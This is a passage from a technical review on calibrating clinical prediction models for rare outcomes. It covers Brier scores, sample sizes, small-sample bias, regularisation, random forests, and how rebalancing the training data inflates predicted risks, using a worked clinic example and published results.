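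That last belief is especially risky with rare events. In an example that Hoessly takes from earlier work, a patient has a true risk of 10%. One model predicts 0% and another predicts 25%. The score depends on the size of an error but not its direction, so the first model has the lower expected score, 0.1000 against 0.1125, because it is off by 10 percentage points and the second by 15. Many doctors would still prefer the second, since the first rules out an event that happens to one such patient in ten.

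Large errors in predicted risk can also change the Brier score only slightly. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Hoessly simulated patients with risks taken from a model of osteoporosis. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.054, and adding 10 percentage points to every patient's predicted risk raised it only to 0.064. In repeated simulations of 300 patients, the ranges of scores for the two sets of predictions overlapped heavily.

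A model's Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the score from always predicting the prevalence. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a system for reading chest X-rays. Its neural network, tested on 14 findings that were mostly rare, had an average Brier score of 0.0453 and an ECE of 0.018, both of which look strong. A model that ignored the images and always predicted each finding's prevalence would have scored 0.0472, so the network improved on it by only 4%. The Vietnamese heart-failure study made the same comparison, and its best model did worse than the baseline. It scored 0.085, while predicting the 9.1% death rate for everyone would have scored 0.0826.

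### Are the probabilities of rare-class cases too low?

An overall score can look good while a model does badly on the few patients who are ill, so some researchers measure each class separately. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses class-wise calibration, which compares the predicted and observed frequencies of one class at a time. With only two classes this adds nothing, because a predicted risk of disease that is 19.5 points too low means a predicted probability of health that is 19.5 points too high. Other researchers split the patients by outcome instead.

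The best-known example is Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*. They argued that classifiers trained on imbalanced data "systematically underestimate the probabilities for minority class instances", even when calibration looks good overall, and said that nobody had explored the problem before. They expanded the work in *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data* (2014). Their measure, the stratified Brier score, is simply two Brier scores:

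Brier score for cases = average of (1 − p)² over the patients who have the disease

Brier score for non-cases = average of p² over the patients who do not

Wallace and Dahabreh's remedy combines bagging with calibration. The developer draws samples in which the two classes are equally common, trains a classifier on each, calibrates each classifier on balanced data, and averages their probabilities. They reported that this greatly improved results for the rare class with little effect on overall calibration. They also suggested using the spread of the probabilities across the samples as a measure of uncertainty.

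We can test the claim on the clinic's correct model, because all its probabilities are known to be right. Of the 200 patients with the disease, 45 had a predicted risk of 0.5%, 80 had 10% and 75 had 37.5%, an average of 18%. (The match with the faulty software's figure is a coincidence.) Their Brier score is 0.69, while that of the 9,800 healthy patients is 0.003. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet by the reasoning of Wallace and Dahabreh it badly underestimates the risk of the people who are ill. The 45 patients with a predicted risk of 0.5% were rated so low because nothing in their features distinguishes them from the 8,955 healthy people with the same prediction.

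Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) make this criticism directly in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*. They argue that Wallace and Dahabreh largely showed that the predicted probabilities of rare-class cases were small, not that these were too small. In one of their simulations of a rare event, none of a million cases had a true probability above 6%. Even a model that predicted these probabilities exactly would have had a Brier score of at least 0.88 on the cases where the event occurred.

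Wallace and Dahabreh also had a theoretical argument, based on logistic regression's known tendency to underestimate rare events in small samples. Phelps and colleagues calculate that, with 500 patients and a prevalence of 2%, this bias would lower a probability of 50% to 48.8%, which is far too little to explain the low scores. Some classifiers may still underestimate the risk of a rare class, but a low average predicted risk among known cases doesn't show that they do. To show that, an analyst has to group patients by predicted risk and count how many in each group turn out to be ill, as a calibration curve does.

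Other studies have drawn the same conclusion from the same kind of evidence. *Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification* reports Brier scores of 0.02 to 0.08 for women with normal results and 0.70 to 0.86 for women with high-grade disease, and takes this as a sign that its models are strongly biased towards the normal state. The gap in the clinic is just as wide, even though there is no bias there. *Evaluating the three-level approach of the U-smile method for imbalanced binary classification* shows how closely the gap follows the class proportions. When 1% of the patients had the event, the model's Brier score was 0.954 for patients with the event and 0.002 for the rest. At 50% the scores were nearly equal, at 0.203 and 0.214, and at 99% they had reversed to 0.002 and 0.938.

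Prati and Johari (2026) explain in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the two scores extend sensitivity and specificity to predicted probabilities. If a model predicts only 0% or 100%, the score for cases is the share of cases it misses and the score for non-cases is its false-alarm rate. Like sensitivity and specificity, the scores stay the same when an analyst applies a fixed model to a population with more or fewer cases, as long as each class keeps its own distribution of predictions. They change when a developer refits the model at a new prevalence, because a calibrated model must then change everyone's predicted risk.

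Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, propose adding the Brier score for cases to the Brier score for non-cases, a sum they call the Balanced Brier score. About 90% of the 68 articles on chest X-ray classifiers they reviewed reported no measure that calibration affects. In their own experiments, the ordinary Brier score was similar across findings, but the score for cases was much worse for rare findings. They recognise that a poor Balanced Brier score can result from poor discrimination as well as poor calibration.

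Adding the scores gives the 200 cases as much total weight as the 9,800 non-cases, as though half the population were ill. The predictions that do best on that sum are those that would be correct at a prevalence of 50%. For the clinic's three groups, those predictions are 20%, 84% and 97%.

| Model | Brier score, cases | Brier score, non-cases | Sum (Balanced Brier) | Ordinary Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
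| Calibrated model | 0.693 | 0.003 | 0.696 | 0.016 |
| Top 200 shown 18% | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.017 |
| Risks as if half were ill | 0.155 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.101 |
| 100% for everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.980 |

The Balanced Brier score detects the software fault, but it strongly favours a model that assigns a risk of 20% to 9,000 patients whose risk is 0.5%. For the same reason, the remedy of Wallace and Dahabreh needs caution. A developer who calibrates on balanced samples and never converts the result back to the real prevalence will lower the Brier score for cases even if the original probabilities were right. Overall calibration changed little in their data, which suggests that the damage there was smaller than in the clinic, but the better score for cases does not show that the new probabilities are more accurate.

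Collell and colleagues compared bagging with rebalanced samples and bagging with the natural class proportions on 36 datasets. Rebalancing gave a significantly lower Brier score for the rare class, and the natural proportions gave a lower one for the frequent class. Calibration curves showed that the natural proportions produced well-calibrated probabilities on 21 of the 36 datasets, whereas the rebalanced methods overestimated the probability of the rare class. The researchers point out that a model could get a perfect score on the rare class by giving every case a probability of 1 of belonging to it, and they advise caution with the stratified Brier score.

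*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) shows the same trade-off during training. In models that classify clinical conditions, it finds a much higher Brier score for positive than for negative labels. Giving positive labels more weight in training narrowed the gap but worsened both the score for negative labels and the overall score. The study concludes that such weighting moves calibration error from one class to the other. The initial gap in Brier score alone would not be evidence of miscalibration, but the study found the same trend with ECE.

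### How many events a calibration curve needs

When a disease is rare, even a large study can have too few events to judge calibration. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested six published models on them. They recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. At the clinic's prevalence of 2%, a study would need about 5,000 patients to include 100 events.

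In later simulations reported in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, even 100 or 200 events did not always give precise estimates, especially of calibration. An applied example needed 531 events to estimate the calibration slope well. The clinic would need 26,550 patients to reach that number. No single threshold suits every study, because precision also depends on the prevalence and on how widely the predicted risks are spread. Before collecting data, researchers can instead run simulations for their own model and population to work out how many events they need.

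*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* uses 100 simulated calibration curves to show how small samples can mislead. The simulated model predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, and each curve uses 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorate. The model is perfectly calibrated by construction, but the curves scatter widely around the diagonal, so an analyst with only one curve could easily report miscalibration that does not exist.

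An analyst could just as easily miss a real fault. Suppose someone tests the faulty clinic software on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. The 95% interval around the calibration intercept of 0.24 would run from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the interval around the slope of 1.15 from about 0.8 to 1.5, so both would include the ideal values of 0 and 1. The highest-risk group would contain only about 20 patients. The share of them with the disease would typically fall anywhere between 16% and 59%, a range that includes the 18% the software shows. With all 10,000 patients and 200 cases, the range narrows to between 31% and 44%, which excludes 18% and makes the fault clear. The Vietnamese heart-failure study had even fewer cases than the 1,000-patient example, with 13 deaths in its test set.

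## Why probabilities for rare classes can be wrong

The clinic's model flags nobody at a 50% cut-off, although all its probabilities are right. Other models give wrong probabilities, and changing the cut-off does not make those probabilities safe to tell a patient.

Logistic regression has some built-in protection. Developers usually fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, point out that the fitted intercept (the constant term) then always satisfies

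sum over patients of (y − p) = 0

where y is 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 for anyone else, and p is the predicted risk. The predicted risks therefore add up to the number of events in the training data. A logistic regression fitted to the clinic's 10,000 patients would predict exactly 200 cases, however rare the disease was.

The model can still distribute those 200 cases wrongly among the patients, as two faulty versions of the clinic's model show.

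| Model | 9,000 patients | 800 patients | 200 patients | Cases predicted | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5% | 10% | 37.5% | 200 | 1 |
| Too extreme | 0.24% | 10.2% | 48.4% | 200 | 0.8 |
| Too flat | 1.4% | 6.2% | 13.3% | 200 | 2 |

Both faulty models predict the correct average risk. The extreme one exaggerates the differences between patients, so it gives the 200 people at highest risk a nearly 50% chance of disease. The flat one understates the differences, so a doctor who refers patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more would refer nobody. Small samples tend to make predictions too extreme, and strong measures against overfitting tend to make them too flat.

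### Too few events

King and Zeng (2001), political scientists who study outcomes such as wars, argue in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations. Wallace and Dahabreh later relied on this argument.

Suppose a blood test reads higher in ill patients, and a study includes thousands of healthy patients but only five ill ones. The healthy sample gives an accurate estimate of how high a healthy reading can go. But the lowest of the five ill readings is almost always higher than the lowest in the whole ill population. The fitted boundary between the groups is therefore too high, which favours the frequent class.

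For a model with one feature whose weight is already known, King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the bias in the intercept:

bias ≈ (prevalence − 0.5) / (n × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

where n is the number of cases. The result is negative whenever the prevalence is below 50%, so the intercept is too low on average. With 20 events in 2,000 cases, the bias is (0.01 − 0.5) / (2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or −0.025. With 2 events in 200 cases the prevalence is the same, but the bias is −0.25. On the log-odds scale, a shift of −0.025 turns a risk of 10% into 9.8%, and a shift of −0.25 turns it into 8.0%. At the clinic's size, with 200 events in 10,000 cases, the bias is only −0.0025.

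An estimated probability can be unbiased even when the corresponding log-odds is biased. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and two studies of 200 patients each find 1 event and 3 events. The estimated risks are 0.5% and 1.5%, which average exactly 1%. The corresponding log-odds are −5.29 and −4.18, which average −4.74. This is below the true value of −4.60 and converts back to a risk of 0.87%. The average log-odds is too low because reducing the risk from 1% to 0.5% changes the log-odds more than increasing it from 1% to 1.5%.

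King and Zeng note that maximum likelihood keeps the average prediction equal to the event rate. In their simulations with 1,000 cases, about 2.8% of them events, the intercept was too low and the feature's weight was too high, partly to compensate for the low intercept. They describe this pattern as typical but not universal. A weight that is too high makes predictions too extreme, so predictions for the patients at highest risk may be too high, whereas the usual complaint is that probabilities for rare classes are too low.

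Researchers disagree about how to correct these probabilities. King and Zeng first correct the weights and then adjust each probability for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the data are equally compatible with a risk of 1% and a risk of 4%. Averaging the log-odds gives a risk of about 2%, but averaging the risks themselves gives 2.5%. King and Zeng prefer the second kind of estimate, although they accept that it is biased upwards. In their simulations, it had a lower root mean squared error against the true probabilities than ordinary logistic regression or a nearly unbiased alternative.

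Puhr and colleagues object to how such corrections change the average predicted probability. They use Firth's method, a common way to remove small-sample bias from a model's weights. It has the same effect as adding a few imaginary patients, half of whom have the event. In their example, the event occurs in 5 of 100 patients without a risk factor and in 1 of 5 patients with it.

| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average risk |
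|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5% | 20% | 5.71% |
| Firth's method | 5.44% | 25% | 6.38% |
| Firth's method with a new intercept | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% |

Firth's method overestimates the average risk by 11.6%. Puhr and colleagues show that King and Zeng's preferred estimate doubles this bias, which here would give an average predicted risk of about 7.0%. Their remedy, in the last row, keeps Firth's weights but re-estimates the intercept. The Statistical Horizons blog post *logistic regression for rare events* suggests there is a case for using penalised methods like Firth's at any sample size. That may be good advice for estimating how strongly a risk factor matters, but telling patients their risk also requires the new intercept.

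### Why more healthy patients add little

In logistic regression, each patient contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the patient's risk. This is 0.005 for a patient at the clinic's lowest risk and 0.234 for one at the highest, so one high-risk patient provides as much information as 47 low-risk ones. The 9,000 lowest-risk patients make up 90% of the clinic but supply only 27% of the information about the intercept.

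Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that, if events (records in the rare class) become ever rarer as a dataset grows, the error in the fitted weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events, rather than the number of records, so halving the error takes four times as many events. King and Zeng worked with 303,814 records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war, and by Wang's result the precision of a model depends on the 1,042. Wang also proves that a developer can discard most of the non-events with almost no loss of precision, provided that many more non-events than events remain and the developer corrects for the discarding.

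King and Zeng's simulations fit this result. They compared their preferred method with ordinary logistic regression and recorded the largest gap between the two predicted risks across a wide range of feature values. This gap measures how much the choice of method changes the predicted risk, not how wrong either method is. The table sorts their results by the expected number of events.

| Expected events | Cases | Event rate | Largest gap (percentage points) |
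|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 1.1% | 4 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 3 |
| 14 | 500 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 2 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 2.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.15% | 1.8 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 2.8% | 1 |

The gap shrinks steadily as the number of events grows, and the dataset of 20,000 cases does hardly better than one of 1,000 with about as many events. In the blog post's simpler example, 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, but 200 among 10,000, as in the clinic, may be fine.

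Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, prove that for a fixed sample size, the error in a predicted risk grows without limit relative to the risk itself as the event gets rarer. An error of half a percentage point is minor at a risk of 20%, but it is half of a 1% risk. Faletto and Bien suggest learning from more common events that come earlier in the same sequence. If many patients develop a mild form of a disease and few progress to a severe form, and the same features drive both steps, data on the mild form can help estimate the model's weights for the severe form.

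With extremely few events, maximum likelihood can break down. Suppose a study has 3 ill patients and records 10 features. Some weighted sum of the features will often separate the ill patients from all the healthy ones. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow, so the best weights are infinite and the predicted risks approach 0% and 100%. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (Park, 2026) studies this situation, where there are fewer events than features. Firth's method still gives finite weights. Park cites Puhr and colleagues for the claim that the method lowers predicted probabilities, but they found that it raises them when events are rare.

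### Regularisation and underfitting

Developers guard against such extremes with regularisation, which limits how closely a model can follow its training data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises a model in proportion to the sum of its squared weights. Software normally leaves the intercept out of the penalty, so the average prediction stays equal to the event rate. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink and the predicted risks move closer together, as in the flat model above. With an infinite penalty, every patient in the clinic would get a predicted risk of 2%.

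Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, argue that this process harms groups that are already rare in the data. They measure underestimation by dividing the number of cases a classifier labels positive by the number that are positive, so a result below 1 means the classifier underestimates. One experiment uses Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people in which 24% of all people and 11% of women earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained one model with 5 decision trees and another with 50, using gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The models had similar accuracies, 85% and 86%, and both labelled too few people as high earners. The smaller model underestimated more, labelling only 6% of women as high earners.

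In a second experiment, decision trees predicted whether people would reoffend. A tree with 30 end nodes was more accurate on new cases than one with 1,349, but it underestimated reoffending more, especially among white people, the smaller group in the data. Developers who select by accuracy would therefore choose the tree that underestimates reoffending more.

These experiments count labels, though, so they mix errors in the probabilities with the effect of the cut-off. The clinic's correct model would score 0 on this measure, because it labels nobody ill at a cut-off of 50%. If a developer regularised a model of the Adult data so heavily that everyone got a 24% chance of high earnings, it would label no woman a high earner. It would therefore appear to underestimate women's chances completely, although its probability for them would be more than twice the true 11%. Cunningham and Delany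 show convincingly that underfitting reduces the number of rare labels, but they would have had to compare the average predicted probability among women with 11% to find out whether the probabilities for women were too low.

Regularisation can lower the average prediction in more complicated models. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated an estimate of how many people in Melbourne had antibodies to the covid-19 virus in late 2020. Of 4,799 blood donors, 77 tested positive. The statisticians used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible weights. The estimated prevalence kept falling as they added characteristics such as postcode and age group. The model's average prediction for the donors also fell, although it should have stayed close to the share who tested positive.

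In simulations, the problem came mainly from priors that were too weak. As the number of characteristics grew, these priors together pulled the estimates for small groups more strongly towards the average, which changed the model's estimate of the test's false-positive rate. In a separate check, the test was positive for 3 of 800 blood samples from before the pandemic, and at that rate about 18 of the 77 positives would be false. A slightly higher estimate of the false-positive rate therefore noticeably lowers the estimated number of true infections.

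### More features than the data can support

Overfitting is the opposite fault, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. It becomes severe when the number of features approaches the number of cases, as in genetic studies or classifiers trained on hundreds of features extracted from scans. Some weighted sum of the features then usually separates the classes perfectly in the training data, even if the classes overlap in the population.

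Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explain in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* why overfitting hurts the rare class more. They analyse logistic regression and the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes. In their simulated data, the scores of new cases follow a bell curve for each class, and the two curves overlap around the boundary. In the training data, fitting has pushed every score that would have landed on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, back to the edge of the margin. The number of features per case limits the total amount of pushing. Moving the few rare cases uses little of that total, so the widest margin comes from a boundary close to the centre of the rare class, and fitting moves a larger share of that class's scores.

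In one simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, fitting raised the scores of rare training cases, cutting off more than half of their distribution. The scores of new rare cases are not raised in this way, so many fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in single-cell gene activity data, photographs and film reviews. About 128 of the 6,377 film reviews belonged to the rare class, and the classifier used 768 features.

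Lyu and colleagues simulated 100 training cases with 200 features and averaged the results of 100 runs. As the rare class's share of cases fell towards 0, the classifier's error rate rose towards 100% for the rare class and fell towards 0 for the frequent class. Part of this is due to the cut-off. They prove that giving the rare class a wider margin moves the boundary without changing the direction of the weights, which has the same effect as choosing a new cut-off. With the best margin, both classes have the same error rate, but that rate still rises as the rare class shrinks. No cut-off can prevent this, because the weights themselves get worse.

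Lyu and colleagues also found that calibration worsens with imbalance. With 1,000 cases and 500 features, the predicted probabilities for the rare class became more inflated as the class got rarer. This result is harder to interpret because they had already widened the rare class's margin in these models, which raises its scores and would inflate its probabilities even without overfitting. They prove that the mean squared error of the probabilities grows with imbalance, but their evidence that calibration error grows comes from simulations.

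### How random forests compute probabilities

Some calibration errors come from the way a model calculates probabilities. A random forest, for example, builds hundreds of decision trees, each on a random resample of the patients and with only a random subset of the features available at each split. A new patient ends up in one end node of each tree. The forest calculates the share of training patients in each of those nodes who had the event, then averages these shares over all the trees.

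Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, mapped the predicted risks in three medical datasets. Logistic regression produced risks that changed smoothly with age or a blood value. The random forests' predictions had peaks of risk around the events in the training data. Where several events lay close together, the peaks merged into a region of high risk, while an isolated event produced a narrow spike.

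The first dataset covered five types of ovarian tumour. On a multiclass version of the AUC, where guessing scores 0.2, the forest scored 0.97 on its training data and 0.56 on new patients. Logistic regression scored 0.52 on both. The spikes did little harm here, probably because a new patient rarely lands exactly on one. In a dataset on types of stroke, two of the four outcomes made up only 3% and 2% of cases. The forest scored 0.89 on its training data but 0.35 on new patients, compared with 0.41 for logistic regression, and it was also poorly calibrated.

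Barreñada and colleagues then simulated 192 scenarios with an event rate of 20% and training sets of 200 or 4,000 patients. On new data, the median calibration slope ranged from 0.45 to 2.34, so the forests' predictions were far too extreme in some scenarios and far too moderate in others. Unlike the slope of a logistic regression, the forests' slopes did not approach 1 as the training data grew. Forests whose predictions were too moderate with 200 patients gave even more moderate predictions with 4,000. A developer therefore cannot expect a larger dataset to fix a forest's calibration.

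A rare disease makes it hard to choose the size of the end nodes. In the simulations, forests with end nodes of at least 2 patients usually did worse on new data than those with at least 20. With 2 patients in a node, its share of ill patients can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the forest can produce values in between only by averaging its trees. Barreñada and colleagues cite advice to require 5% or 10% of the sample in each node. In the clinic, 5% is 500 patients, so a node that contained all 200 patients at highest risk would also have to contain at least 300 others. Even if these 300 all came from the 10% group, the node's share of ill patients would be 21% instead of 37.5%. Choosing the node size by a proper score is more flexible. In the three medical datasets, it led to minimum sizes of 8, 261 and 591 patients, or between 0.1% and 3.9% of the training data.

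### Does TabPFN lean towards the frequent class?

McDowell and colleagues also examined a newer model, TabPFN-2.5, the pretrained network for tables. They averaged its calibration curves over the 11 datasets and over sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 labelled examples. The model was well calibrated when the classes were equally represented in the examples. As the rare class's share fell, the curve moved further from the diagonal, showing a growing bias towards the frequent class.

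This apparent bias towards the frequent class may only reflect the test set, half of which belonged to the rare class. Suppose 10% of the labelled examples belong to the rare class and the model correctly gives a case a 10% chance of belonging to it, or odds of 1 to 9. In a test set with equal classes, the overall odds of belonging to the rare class are 9 times as high, so the odds for such cases become 1 to 1, and 50% of them belong to the rare class. On the calibration curve, the model then seems to underestimate their risk by 40 percentage points.

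Another of their results suggests that the probabilities may be close to correct. On one dataset, the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy followed the rare class's share of the examples as it went from 5% to 50%, as Collell and colleagues proved it would for a calibrated model. Settling the question would require testing TabPFN on cases with the same class proportions as its examples. McDowell and colleagues did find a loss of ranking ability with imbalance. On the same dataset, with only 25 labelled examples, the AUC was much lower when 10% were rare than when half were. The likely cause is again a shortage of events, because 10% of 25 is only two or three examples.

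### Which causes matter at clinical sample sizes

In a typical clinical dataset, the small-sample bias in the intercept is the least serious of these problems. The table shows its size, calculated with King and Zeng's formula, for a model without features at a prevalence of 2%. The last column shows the range in which about two-thirds of the estimates would fall by chance.

| Patients | Events | A 2% risk after the intercept bias | Range from chance alone |
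|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 1.91% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.95% | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.00% | 1.9% to 2.1% |

Even with 10 events, the random error in the estimate is several times as large as the bias. Consistent with this, predictions in simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues were right on average with as few as about 25 events.

The number of events per feature matters more. Kuh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events per feature, or up to 50 if the developer lets the data decide which features to keep, though later research found that the sample size and the event rate also matter. By this rule, the clinic's 200 events would support 10 to 20 features chosen in advance, or as few as 4 chosen from the data. A hospital with 1,000 patients and 20 events could use only one or two. Most developers would use more and rely on regularisation, so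 they need to check the calibration slope on new patients to see whether the penalty was too weak or too strong. The extreme overfitting that Lyu and colleagues describe is unlikely in a model with ten features and 10,000 patients, but is a realistic danger for a scan classifier with hundreds of features and a few hundred patients. Developers need to check the slope of a random forest at any sample size.

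## What rebalancing the training data does to predicted probabilities

The largest errors in the predicted probabilities of a rare class often come from rebalancing the training data, which developers do on purpose. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* describes a typical case. The researchers used a diabetes registry to predict which patients would spend many days in hospital the following year. Models trained on the original data labelled almost everyone as a non-case, so the researchers judged them "not useful" and dropped them. Yet these models had about the same AUC as the ones the researchers kept, which were trained on extra copies of the rare cases. Lowering the cut-off might have been enough to make the discarded models useful. The extra copies also distorted the predicted probabilities.

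### Four ways to rebalance

Developers mostly rebalance in one of four ways, and usually aim for equal classes (1:1). Random undersampling discards frequent-class cases. In the clinic, it would keep the 200 ill patients and a random 200 of the 9,800 healthy ones. Wang's result that discarding healthy patients loses little precision holds only while many more healthy than ill patients remain, so it does not apply at 1:1. For a feature with a weak effect, the variance of the estimated weight is roughly proportional to 1/(number ill) + 1/(number healthy). Undersampling the clinic's data to 1:1 raises this sum from 0.0051 to 0.01, about as much as losing half of the ill patients would.

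Random oversampling draws rare-class cases with replacement until the classes are equal in size. Each of the clinic's ill patients would then appear in about 49 rows. This keeps all the data but adds no information.

SMOTE adds invented patients instead of copies. For an ill patient with features x₁, the software finds the most similar ill patients, normally five of them, and picks one at random. If that patient has features x₂, the invented patient has

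x_new = x₁ + λ × (x₂ − x₁)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new patient therefore lies somewhere on the straight line between two real ones. If one ill patient is 60 years old with a blood value of 10 and the other is 70 with a blood value of 14, then λ = 0.25 gives an ill patient aged 62.5 with a value of 11. The clinic would need 9,600 invented patients, 48 for each real one. Interpolation makes no sense for yes-or-no features such as smoking, so developers have to round the result or use a variant of SMOTE for mixed data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that it can also produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient would have.

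Class weights make errors on rare cases count for more during training, without changing the data. For the clinic, a developer would multiply the penalty for an error on each ill patient by 49.

### Why everyone's odds go up

Undersampling and oversampling select patients by class and ignore their features. Among the ill patients in the balanced data, the features therefore have the same distribution as before, and so do those of the healthy patients. Each patient's likelihood ratio stays the same, but the starting odds in Bayes' rule go up from π/(1 − π) to 1, where π is the prevalence. A model that learns the balanced data perfectly thus multiplies everyone's correct odds by

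(1 − π) / π

which is the same as adding ln((1 − π)/π) to everyone's log-odds. At the clinic's prevalence of 2% the factor is 0.98/0.02, or 49, and the log-odds rise by 3.89. The table shows where this comes from in the oversampled data.

| Correct risk | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Ill rows after oversampling | Risk in the balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,955 | 45 | 2,205 | 19.8% |
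| 10% | 720 | 80 | 3,920 | 84.5% |
| 37.5% | 125 | 75 | 3,675 | 96.7% |
| All patients | 9,800 | 200 | 9,800 | 50% |

Undersampling gives the same risks on average. In the lowest group, it keeps all 45 ill patients and about 183 of the 8,955 healthy ones, so the share who are ill is again 19.8%.

The patients' risk ranking stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.86. But the predicted probabilities now add up to 2,648 cases instead of 200, and the Brier score rises from 0.016 to 0.101. That is about five times the score of a model that ignores the features and predicts 2% for everyone.

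Class weights have the same effect by a different route. Suppose a share q of some group is ill and the developer gives each ill patient a weight of w. If the model predicts p for the whole group, its average penalty under the logarithmic score is

−w × q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

and this is lowest where

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

A weight of 49 multiplies the predicted odds by 49, just as 49 copies do. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model with a weight of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else, which multiplies the odds by 124. A person with a true risk of 0.1% would get a predicted risk of 11%, and a person with a true risk of 0.8% would get 50%.

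The formula also works for milder rebalancing, where the factor is the odds of disease in the training data divided by the odds in the population. Andersen and colleagues tested only 1:1 and suggest that a milder ratio, such as one ill patient to four healthy ones, might distort the probabilities less. In the clinic, that ratio would multiply the odds by 12.25 instead of 49. The three groups would get predicted probabilities of 5.8%, 57.6% and 88.0%, which are closer to the true values than before but still far off.

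Rebalancing appears to work because it changes the predicted labels. If a model's odds are 49 times too high, a 50% cut-off flags everyone whose correct risk is 2% or more. In the clinic that means 1,000 patients, the same ones that the correct model flags at a 2% cut-off. Rebalancing to 1:1 therefore has the same effect as setting the cut-off at the prevalence, which implicitly treats a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who considers a missed case only 19 times as bad would use a 5% cut-off, but applying it to the rebalanced model's probabilities would flag all 10,000 patients.

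The two routes also perform almost equally on real data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues built models to tell malignant from benign ovarian tumours in premenopausal women, using age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour. They trained on 2,695 women, of whom 518 had a malignancy, and tested on 674 others. At a 50% cut-off, a logistic regression fitted to the original data detected 31% of the malignancies (sensitivity) and correctly classified 96% of the benign tumours (specificity). Lowering the cut-off to the training prevalence of 19.2%, or rebalancing the data and keeping the 50% cut-off, gave sensitivities between 69% and 75% and specificities between 74% and 78%.

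### Checking the formula against published models

If rebalancing adds a constant to the log-odds, the calibration intercept of a rebalanced model should be close to −ln((1 − π)/π), where π is the event prevalence. For the ovarian data this is −ln(2,177/518), or −1.44. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured intercepts from −1.32 for SMOTE to −1.50 for undersampling, and the 95% intervals around both include −1.44. Without rebalancing the intercept was about 0.05. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model, so a researcher who checked only discrimination would have missed the miscalibration. For a woman with a 10% risk of malignancy, adding 1.44 to the log-odds gives a predicted risk of 32%.

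The same researchers ran simulations with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. The formula gives intercepts of −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85 for these rates. The researchers report median intercepts after rebalancing of −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower, respectively.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derive how the probabilities a model learns from balanced data relate to the original ones. In their simulations and in data from the International Stroke Trial, models trained on balanced data were very poorly calibrated but discriminated as well as models corrected for the shift in probabilities.

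Andersen and colleagues ran the broadest check on real patients, using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of published risk models to retrain their models, changing only the class proportions in the training data, and tested every version on patients with the classes in their natural proportions. The table compares some of the calibration intercepts they report with the formula's predictions.

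| Outcome (event rate) | Model | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women (34.9%) | Logistic regression | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Raised ketones (21.6%) | Logistic regression | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes (13.9%) | Neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease (11.1%) | Logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
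| Death within 48 hours in intensive care (4.6%) | Gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%) | XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

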